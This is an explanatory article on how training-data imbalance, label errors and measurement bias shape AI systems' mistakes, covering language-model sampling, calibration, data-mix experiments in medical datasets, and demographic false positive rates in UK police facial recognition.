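# Training-data bias, unreliable AI outputs, and what companies tell users about them

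## How training data shape an AI system's errors

Training-data bias is the tendency of an AI system to make more mistakes about some people, languages or facts than about others because of the examples it learned from. These examples, called training data, may be labelled photographs, recordings with transcripts, patient records with diagnoses or, for a chatbot, an enormous body of text. Developers run a procedure that finds patterns in the examples, instead of writing rules for recognising a face or a tumour, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new cases. If the training data contain few examples of a group or describe it wrongly, the patterns usually fit that group badly. A model's outputs are also estimates, so some will be wrong even when the data are good. Companies that sell AI products tell users about these weaknesses in notices that range from a single line under a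 chat box to long technical reports.

### Why training favours the majority

A model starts training with arbitrary values for its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. It computes an answer for each training example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the one recorded as correct. Software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. After many rounds, the model has settled on something close to the rule that makes the fewest errors across all the examples. Statisticians call this method empirical risk minimisation, and it counts errors without regard to which people they affect.

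Suppose a model can learn one of two rules. Rule 1 is wrong for 5% of group A and 30% of group B. Rule 2 is wrong for 10% of each group.

| Training data | Rule | Errors on A | Errors on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 from A, 100 from B | 1 | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| 1,900 from A, 100 from B | 2 | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| 1,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 1 | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| 1,000 from A, 1,000 from B | 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

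With the lopsided dataset, training selects rule 1, which is wrong six times as often for group B as for group A. With equal numbers from each group, it selects rule 2, as it does whenever group B makes up more than a fifth of the examples. Ten times as much data in the original proportions would produce 1,250 errors under rule 1 and 2,000 under rule 2, so training would still select rule 1, because only the proportions affect the choice. Making the dataset representative, so that it closely matches the people the system will serve, does not prevent this. If group B is 5% of the population, the lopsided dataset already matches the population's proportions exactly. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, likewise argue that even a representative sample will probably leave a model less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of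 the population.

The general form is short. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, split the average loss by group, where *n* is the number of examples:

average loss = (*n*_A / *n*) × (average loss on A) + (*n*_B / *n*) × (average loss on B)

Each group in the training data influences corrections to the model's parameters in proportion to its share of the data. One example is the automatic marking of school science tests in California, where high-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of all responses. A marking model therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent writers, and it tends to mark good answers by English learners too low.

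A large model can in principle learn one rule for the majority and a better one for a minority, provided the data include enough minority examples, but this may take a long time. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that under strong imbalance, a solution fitted to the majority alone lies very close to the one fitted to everybody, and that training can stay near the majority solution for a long time. In one of their experiments, the minority formed about 3% of a set of images. An image-recognition network already fitted to the majority needed, on average, 469 more passes through the data to reach the solution that also fitted the minority, though the parameters of the two solutions differed by only about 0.6%. Developers of such networks commonly stop training after a few hundred passes.

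Developers can also train a system to reduce the error of whichever group fares worst. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reproduces an artificial example in which the usual training aim yields 97% correct answers for the majority and 58% for the minority, while the worst-group aim yields 83% and 82%. The minority gains 24 percentage points and the majority loses 14, so total errors rise when the majority is much larger than the minority. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group does not guarantee equal treatment. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same imprecision in a shared model can raise one group's error more than another's when the groups' characteristics differ. *Representation Matters* (2021) relates a group's error to its number of examples using a formula with separate constants for each group.

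Average error rates then hide the differences between groups. If 90% of users meet an error rate of 2% and the other 10% meet one of 20%, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and the developer can truthfully advertise 96.2% accuracy. Test data can hide the gap further if they include too few people from the affected group. Suresh and Guttag note that dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two well-known face datasets used for testing, so a system could misjudge every one of them, make no other mistake, and still score above 92% on either. Testers have to measure subgroup performance, the error rate for each group alone, to see the gap.

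### Four faults in the data

People use "biased data" to mean other things besides a shortage of examples, and Suresh and Guttag object that the phrase is too broad to help anyone decide what to fix. They imagine two engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women than on men, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates job candidates and seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the model's ratings don't change, because it learns from human assessors' ratings and the new ones reflect the same prejudice as the old.

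An AI system can make more errors on material that is under-represented in its training data. ImageNet, for example, is a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers have used widely to train and test image recognition. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did worse at several categories, including "bridegroom", on photographs from countries such as India and Pakistan.

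Label bias often arises because developers use something easy to record, such as arrests, in place of what they want to measure, such as crime. Where police patrol one district more heavily than another, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, so a model trained on arrest records learns patrol patterns as well as crime patterns. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't correct this, because the model only learns to predict arrests more precisely. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a test for this problem in medical datasets. From a small sample, the test estimates how hard each group's cases are to learn, then recommends either collecting more data from the disadvantaged group or using a different label. On chest X-rays, data collection guided by the test narrowed the gaps between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the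 finding. On insurance claims, the test recommended a different label.

A dataset can also have plenty of examples and correct labels but contain less accurate measurements for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for example, are fingertip clips that estimate oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* examined five devices that the English health service supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, and all five gave higher readings on darker skin at the same true oxygen level. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* cites an earlier analysis of hospital data in which low oxygen went undetected in 17% of Black patients and 6.2% of white patients. A model that uses such readings as input also takes in their error. *Bias in vital signs?* provides some direct evidence that the readings contain information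 about skin colour. Its models predicted patients' ethnicity better from vital signs with oximeter readings (0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than from the same signs with oxygen measured inside an artery (0.60).

The last fault arises when conditions change between training and use. Suresh and Guttag observe that data from Boston may not suit Indianapolis, and that thirty-year-old data from Boston may not suit the city today. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a harsher example from India, where engineers designed fingerprint checks under controlled conditions and officials installed them in shops that hand out subsidised food. Many of the customers were labourers whose work had worn down their fingerprints. The harm grew when shop operators treated the machine's rejection as final. Accepting a wrong output in this way is called overreliance.

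### From a score to an answer

Many AI systems are classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", or "match" and "no match". A classifier computes a score, such as 0.83 for spam, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. A higher threshold lets more spam through, while a lower one increases the false positive rate, the share of genuine messages that the filter blocks. Which mistake is worse depends on how the system is used, and the people using it may disagree with the people it affects. Police may want to miss as few dangerous people as possible, while residents may care more about false accusations.

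Small errors also matter more near a threshold. Suppose a clinic's alarm sounds when blood oxygen falls below 92%, and a patient whose true level is 91% gets a reading of 93%. An error of two points barely changes a device's average accuracy, but here it keeps the alarm from sounding, so the patient may not get help. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* found that differences by skin tone barely affected overall accuracy, yet the devices missed far more true cases of low oxygen in patients with darker skin and raised fewer false alarms for them.

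A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also works with scores. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose people ask what a certain town mainly exported in 1850, and the model gives "wool" 60%, "timber" 30% and "salt" 10%. Of ten people who ask, about six will read wool, three timber and one salt. Any two people have a 54% chance of getting different answers. The difference comes from the random draw, since the model is the same for each user and looks nothing up.

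A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 shifts the probabilities in the example to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Changing the temperature does not change what the model has learned, according to teaching material from the University of New Mexico. If the town in fact exported timber, a lower temperature makes the chatbot's answers more consistent but also more often wrong.

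Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that gave one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of other requests the server was handling varied. The number of requests processed together changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different result. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. The differences between the Feynman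 texts are harmless, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, early rounding differences can grow until they affect accuracy.

### Errors that survive a second asking

Random sampling makes a model's replies to the same question vary. This causes random error, which repeating the question can reduce. Suppose a model answers "wool" 60% of the time. If wool is correct, a single reply has a 60% chance of being right, but the most common answer among a hundred replies is almost certain to be right. If the correct answer is timber, the most common answer is almost certain to be wrong. The model's preference for wool is then a systematic error. It lies in the parameters the model learned during training, so repeating the question does not remove it. Plausible falsehoods of this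 kind are among the errors people call hallucinations.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are in openly available models. For each trivia or science question, they compared the model's preferred answer with fifteen randomly sampled answers. They separated unanimous errors, where all sixteen answers agreed, from scattered ones, where they did not. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but their unanimous errors held steady or rose slightly. A standard detector that treats disagreement as a warning sign scored 0.88 on one model's scattered errors and 0.46 on its unanimous ones, where 0.5 is chance. Checking answers against a different model looks more promising. When one model was unanimously wrong, a larger model from another company made the same unanimous error on only 9.6% of the questions. Tan and colleagues suspect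 that widespread misconceptions in the training data cause some unanimous errors, but they did not test this.

Many newer chatbots reason through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models with and without this reasoning on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and it reduced by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A user of such a model should therefore see fewer errors, but is less likely to expose one by asking again.

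### Calibration

A model that makes errors could at least indicate how likely its answers are to be right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but answered correctly 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and tended to be underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a stranger's age at death and estimated the probability that the guess was right to within a year. Their average estimate was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

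Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored fifteen models by the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, which rewards both accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random among four options with 25% stated confidence scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, but five of the fifteen did worse than such guessing.

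Good calibration on one task also does not carry over to another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that several models from June 2026 were overconfident by more than 20 points when telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol, among the July leaders, was within a fraction of a point of perfect calibration. But in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the Ultra version of the same model badly overconfident about open problems in mathematics. It gave itself a 61.7% chance of success on average and solved 9 of 87, or 10.3%. The study's design probably explains part of that gap, because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or better, which favours overestimates. Its ratings were still useful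 for ranking problems, since a problem it solved had a higher rating than one it failed about 71% of the time.

Average calibration can be misleading, just as average accuracy can. If answers given at 80% confidence are right 84% of the time for nine users in ten and 44% of the time for the tenth, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident for one user in ten.

### Kinds of limitation notice

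Chatbots seldom attach a confidence figure to an answer, so users mostly depend on what the provider tells them in general terms. A limitation notice is any statement by a provider about where its system is unreliable. The main kinds are:

- an interface warning, a short line on the screen, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info";
- a caution inside an answer, for example advice to see a doctor;
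- a help page or user guide, which explains common errors in ordinary language;
- a model card or system card, a published document that sets out intended use, test results and known limits;
- instructions for use, which go to a professional buyer such as a hospital or a police force;
- terms of service, the contract in which the provider disclaims responsibility for accuracy.

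## Experiments that change the mix of training data

AI systems often do worse for groups that are scarce in their training data, but scarcity may not be the reason. Doctors who see few patients from a group may diagnose them less accurately, which puts wrong labels in the data, and some diseases are harder to spot in some bodies. To separate these causes, researchers train a model many times on datasets of the same size and change only the share that comes from one group. If accuracy for the group rises with its share, under-representation was causing some of the errors, but if accuracy stays flat, they have another cause. These studies have found effects ranging from none to strong.

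### A formula for a group's error

*Representation Matters* models the error on a group *g* as a sum:

error on *g* ≈ σ² · *n*_g^(−*p*) + τ² · *n*^(−*q*) + δ

Here *n*_g is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the number across all groups. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on σ², and the exponent *p* determines how fast it shrinks. With *p* = 0.5, quadrupling the group's examples halves it. The second term is the part that examples from any group can reduce, for instance by teaching the model the general look of a lung on an X-ray. It shrinks as the whole dataset grows, at a rate that depends on *q*. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because the measurements are too poor to settle some cases. σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups.

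Suppose that σ² and τ² are both 1, *p* and *q* are both 0.5, δ is 0.05 and the dataset has 10,000 examples.

| Examples from the group | Own-group term | Shared term | δ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.074 |

Most of the gain comes early. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples removes about 0.07 of error, and the next 4,000 remove less than 0.02. If a developer starts with 100 examples from the group, adding 400 more from that group would lower the error to about 0.105, while adding 990,000 from other groups would lower it only to 0.151.

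σ² is 0 when group membership has no bearing on the task and the model ignores it. The first term then vanishes, and the error is 0.06 for any mix. No amount of data removes δ. With a million examples, half of them from the group, the error in the original example would still be 0.052.

Because each additional example from a group reduces its error by less than the one before, a dataset that mirrors the population is usually not the best choice, even for a developer who cares only about average error. With the values above, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples. Raising its share from 10% to 19% lowers the group's error from 0.092 to 0.083 and raises everyone else's by less than 0.001.

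Real datasets differ in which term dominates. When the researchers fitted the formula to small photographs of animals and vehicles, the shared term was close to zero, so only a group's own examples helped. For book reviews, online-course records and census data, the shared term had the larger coefficient, though it also shrank faster as the dataset grew. The fitted values are unstable, however. In one test, the researchers fitted the formula to ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews each, and used each fit to decide how to divide a new sample of 40,000 between two genres. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The formula therefore seems more useful for understanding why results differ than for setting quotas.

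### Chest X-rays with more men or more women

An early experiment found that an imbalance between the sexes in training data can bias a model. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained image-recognition networks to detect chest diseases on X-rays. They used two public collections, including one of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which covers 14 diseases. They varied the share of training images that came from women (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) but kept the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease among men and among women the same. They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the data and found the same pattern with three network designs.

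Networks trained on images of only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the underrepresented sex supplied a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced dataset. Networks trained on a balanced dataset did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex, although the balanced dataset contained half as many images of it.

Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to structural differences between male and female images. One candidate is breast tissue. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that its shadow can hide or confuse signs of disease in the lower lungs, which makes women's X-rays harder for human radiologists to read too. If breast tissue were the main cause, women's results would lag however many of their images the developer collected, and the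 gap would belong in δ. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) investigated this on the same two collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They concluded that the unequal mix was not the only cause of the gaps between men and women, and that most of the difference came from peculiarities of the datasets rather than from anatomy. They also observe that balancing a dataset is still often the best available remedy, even though it leaves some of the gap.

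### Why the mix matters for some groups and not others

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the experiment. They used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments to be classified as toxic or not. They took a model already trained on a random sample of the data and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on eleven training sets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this for many kinds of group, including age, sex, ethnicity, camera view and the collection an image came from.

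On the real-world datasets, the slope of accuracy on a group against that group's share of the fine-tuning data ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, the model did equally well on older patients whether they made up all of the fine-tuning data or none of it. On skin lesions, leaving out all the images from one source made the model almost 10% less accurate on images from that source.

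Three factors did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from extra examples: how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the model did on it at first, and differences in how common the positive label was within each group. Developers tend to assume that the first two determine where extra examples help most. Chest X-rays of patients with support devices, for example, made up less than 20% of the original images, but increasing their share brought no improvement.

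Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how similarly a neural network represents two groups. Before giving an answer, the network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and inputs it treats alike get similar lists. If the two groups' lists are close together, what the network learns from one group also works for the other, so the mix of training data should matter little. The researchers measured this distance, comparing only cases with the same correct answer. Their main measure is 0 when the two groups' lists follow the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap.

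The model had to classify red and green digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, the model's representations of the two colours were close together, and accuracy on each colour hardly depended on its share of the training data. Telling odd from even does, however, require some notion of which digit is shown. The representations of digits above five and below five were about twice as far apart as those of the two colours, and accuracy on either range fell sharply as its share dropped. Both pairs of groups had equal shares in the original data and equal starting accuracy, so the usual explanations would have predicted no difference between the two pairs.

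The researchers also proved that if the distance between two groups is at most ε, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and no change overall, the group's accuracy can move by at most four percentage points. The theorem shows that groups close together are insensitive to the mix, but not that distant groups are sensitive. For distant groups the evidence is a correlation, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers retrained the whole network. When they trained a model with a penalty on distance between groups, the distance fell by about 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This fits the explanation but is weak support, because there was hardly any effect to remove.

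Their experiment with two large radiology models is closer to practice. Balancing the fine-tuning data by imaging procedure or camera view raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race did little. The models in the main experiment had already trained on both groups before fine-tuning, so the results do not show that such models would do equally well with no women in their data at all. When the researchers retrained whole networks, some effects were up to ten times as large. Alloula and colleagues also point out that finding little or no effect for a coarse division, such as white and non-white patients, does not show that ethnicity is irrelevant.

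### Missing examples compared with wrong labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm caused by a shortage of examples with the harm caused by other faults in the data. They deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets, five of them tables of facts about people or communities and two of them medical images. In one set of experiments they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group. In another they kept everybody but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, for instance by recording high earners as low earners. They did not alter the test data.

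Their main measure compares people who ought to get a positive answer. If the model finds 80% of them in the advantaged group and 70% in the disadvantaged group, the gap is ten percentage points. Some of the results were:

| Task and disadvantaged group | Original gap | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
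| Chest disease, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin tumours, very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| No reoffending, African Americans | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Removing 80% of a group changed no gap by more than about three points. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two cases, both involving women. Mislabelling had much larger effects on several datasets. For women's incomes, getting a fifth of the positive labels wrong did as much damage as leaving women out altogether.

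Wrong labels had little effect in the last two rows, which Ceccon and colleagues attribute to weak proxies. A proxy is information that indirectly reveals group membership, as a first name on a job application often reveals sex. In the income data, the other columns identify a person's sex very well (0.93, where 0.5 is chance), so a model can learn from the wrong labels that women seldom earn much and apply this only to women. In the employment and reoffending data, the other columns identify race much less well (0.68 and 0.69), so the wrong labels lowered the model's estimates for both groups and the gap between them grew less. When the researchers removed the most revealing columns from the income data, wrong labels widened the gap less.

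The two faults can also interact. In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the positive labels wrong, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of training than when it was included. Only one of those six differences was larger than its variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that extra examples may do little good when their labels carry the same error, as in a US health algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it.

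Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the research literature overemphasises under-representation in training data. This seems right for their five tabular datasets. The results above for those datasets come from logistic regression, a simple method that can often learn a good rule from few examples. The case is weaker for images. Ceccon and colleagues used chest X-rays from the same NIH collection as Larrazabal and colleagues, and the gap widened from one point to six when they removed women. The two teams agree on the direction of the effect and differ mostly on how much weight to give it. There is also no common scale for comparing the removal of 80% of a group with the mislabelling of 20% of its positive cases. Ceccon and colleagues themselves warn against treating their findings as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts".

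### Age, sex and education in a Dutch health study

*Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* (Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman, 2025) found that the effect of changing a group's share of the training data can differ between groups in the same dataset, and between diseases for the same group. The researchers used Lifelines, a long-running study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. Their models used health data from the start of the study to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease some years later. They varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%, while keeping the number of people and the proportion who fell ill the same.

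For cardiovascular disease, predictions for people over 50 improved until that group made up about half the training data, then levelled off. Predictions for younger people got worse once their share fell below about 40%. Changing the mix by sex or education had no similar effect. The model predicted the disease better in one sex than in the other, but the gap stayed about the same whatever the mix, so collecting more data from the sex with worse predictions would probably not close it. For diabetes, changing the mix by age, sex or education made no clear difference.

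Vethman and colleagues criticise Larrazabal and colleagues for not separating the effect of the training-data mix from the effect of differences in how common a disease is. The criticism seems only partly fair, because Larrazabal and colleagues matched the number of cases of each disease between the sexes in their X-ray study.

Their own study has a more serious limit. Lifelines records ethnicity, but only 1.3% of participants were non-Western migrants, compared with 3.2% in the region and nearly 15% in the country, and that was too few to test. This kind of experiment needs enough examples of a group to vary its share and still have some left for testing, so it works best for groups that are already fairly well covered. Most of the flat results above concern sex, age, education and broad racial categories, so they provide little evidence about groups that are almost absent from the data.

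### Adding data instead of swapping it

Most of these experiments keep the dataset the same size, so each extra example from one group replaces an example from another. Developers more often add data to what they have, which Vethman and colleagues also tested. Adding younger people's records had almost no effect on one type of model's predictions of cardiovascular disease in older people, and it made the predictions from logistic regression worse.

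*Representation Matters* reports a similar result for skin lesions. Of the 16,965 images in the full training set, 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised performance on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905, where 0.5 is chance.

Pooling records from different hospitals can make a model's predictions better or worse. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, then added records from a second hospital to each hospital's own. Records from one hospital improved predictions at another by 0.08 and worsened them at a third by 0.01. The effect on the worst-served group of patients was even less predictable. When the researchers added records from the three hospitals whose data looked most like the original hospital's, accuracy for that group rose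 from 58% to 83% at one hospital and fell from 75% to 50% at another. They suspect that small samples explain part of these changes, since each hospital's test set had only 400 patient stays to divide among the groups.

Differences in age, sex and race between the hospitals' patients did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. A measure based on all the clinical data was a better predictor, though its correlation with the change in performance was modest (−0.30). A developer who chooses extra data by demographic make-up alone could therefore easily make a poor choice.

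### Is bias a data problem or a design problem?

Sara Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that a model's design contributes to biased results along with its data, because some design choices do more harm than others. She thinks the many researchers who expect better data to cure bias place too little responsibility on the designers of models. She adds that real data are too messy to clean up completely, and that developers cannot always foresee which characteristics will cause trouble. *Bias in the Machine?* (2026) restates her argument, saying that to fix the data, developers must know in advance which sensitive characteristic is responsible for the harm and have a complete and reliable record of it, but they rarely have both.

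Hooker discusses design choices including the length of training and differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Training length matters because a model may learn the patterns of a group that is scarce in the data late, as the experiment by Bachoc and colleagues showed. Differential privacy can hurt small groups because the model has few other records to learn the same pattern from.

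There is also good evidence that the data itself matters. *Representation Matters* tested two changes to the training method on the image datasets, one giving more weight to errors on under-represented groups and the other minimising the error of the worst-served group. Both helped most when a group had a very small share of the data, but neither helped as much as a well-chosen mix, and on book reviews the extra weighting made results worse. The researchers concluded that the dataset's make-up was the most consistent influence on performance. Shen and colleagues' results also support the importance of data, because three very different types of model tended to improve or get worse on the same pairs of hospitals.

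The work on internal representations suggests that the two sides are partly describing the same thing. The large radiology models that Alloula and colleagues tested separated patients by sex and age more than their own single-purpose model did, probably because a general-purpose model has to encode more about each image. A data mix that is good enough for one model may therefore not be enough for another. Hooker's most practical point still holds either way, because changing a model's design can be much less of a burden than collecting comprehensive data.

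### Groups that are hard to sample, and the cost of trying

It may be impossible to collect a representative sample of some groups. The disability rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues this about disabled people in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Under human rights law, disability arises when a long-term impairment meets barriers in a person's surroundings. Datasets often record health conditions instead, which leaves out the barriers. Even as a set of health conditions, disability covers many that are mostly uncommon, and people with the same condition may live very differently. Duell-Piening quotes an earlier warning by Guo and colleagues that AI techniques may treat disabled people as outliers even when the training data include them.

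A larger total would not necessarily help. Suppose that disabled people supply 5,000 of the 10,000 examples in the earlier calculation. If they formed a single group, the formula would give an error of 0.074. If they fell into 50 equal groups by kind of disability, and nothing specific to one kind carried over to another, each group would have 100 examples and an error of 0.16. Duell-Piening mentions, as one alternative, letting people adjust a system to themselves so that it does not have to classify them.

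Collecting more data can also harm the people it describes. Rare records are easier to trace to a person, and a few linked facts, such as migration background, sexual orientation and a disability, may identify somebody the dataset doesn't name. Under some conditions, outsiders can also extract or infer personal data from a trained model. Duell-Piening adds that organisations may pressure people into disclosing irrelevant personal details by requiring them before providing an essential service. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* lists further harms, including companies assigning people the wrong identity or using their data in ways they did not expect, and notes that these risks are most acute for marginalised groups. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports an allegation that Google sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in American cities, in exchange for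 $5 gift cards, to improve its models on darker faces.

Differential privacy would protect the people whose records are easiest to trace, but according to Hooker it can lower accuracy for groups with few examples. Ceccon and colleagues suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly to test systems, because adding it to the training data often changes little. Testing also usually needs fewer people than training. A random sample of 400 is enough to measure an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points, although even 400 people may be hard to find for the rarest disabilities.

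## Facial recognition in police searches and home security

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did much to raise public concern about bias in face software. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and ran them through three commercial services that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Each service misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but all three did far worse on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the same services and on services from two other companies.

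| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, *Gender Shades* | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The companies named in *Gender Shades* all improved, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those of their competitors a year earlier. Microsoft said that it had broadened its training data and improved the classifier, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the data. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is, but this does not lower the error rates. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* also prompted the US standards agency NIST to start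 assessing demographic differences in face recognition in late 2019.

### How a police search works

When UK police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can search for the face in the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of the people in the database were never charged with a crime.

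Software from Cognitec turns each face into a set of numbers and computes how similar the submitted picture is to each custody image. It returns the best-scoring images, called candidates, and leaves out any that score below the threshold. A trained operator compares the candidates with the submitted picture by eye. If the operator thinks one of them shows the same person, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence.

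The software can miss a suspect who is in the database if their photo scores below the match threshold. It can also return a lookalike when the suspect is not in the database. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one match.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Photographers took custody-style pictures of them and less formal ones with phones and cameras, and the volunteers also took selfies. The reference database contained about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with around 30,000 each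 of Asian, Black and white women and men.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the database held another picture of the volunteer and 3,914 in which it did not. With no threshold, the software was almost perfect at ranking. It put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches with a true match present. Without a threshold, however, every search for somebody who isn't in the database also returns a list of strangers. The results at five thresholds were:

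| Threshold | True matches found | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

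At a threshold of 0.8, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the average for Black people does not show the large difference between the sexes. The false positive rate was between 2.2% and 5.2% in the three age groups under 42, compared with 0.1% for older people.

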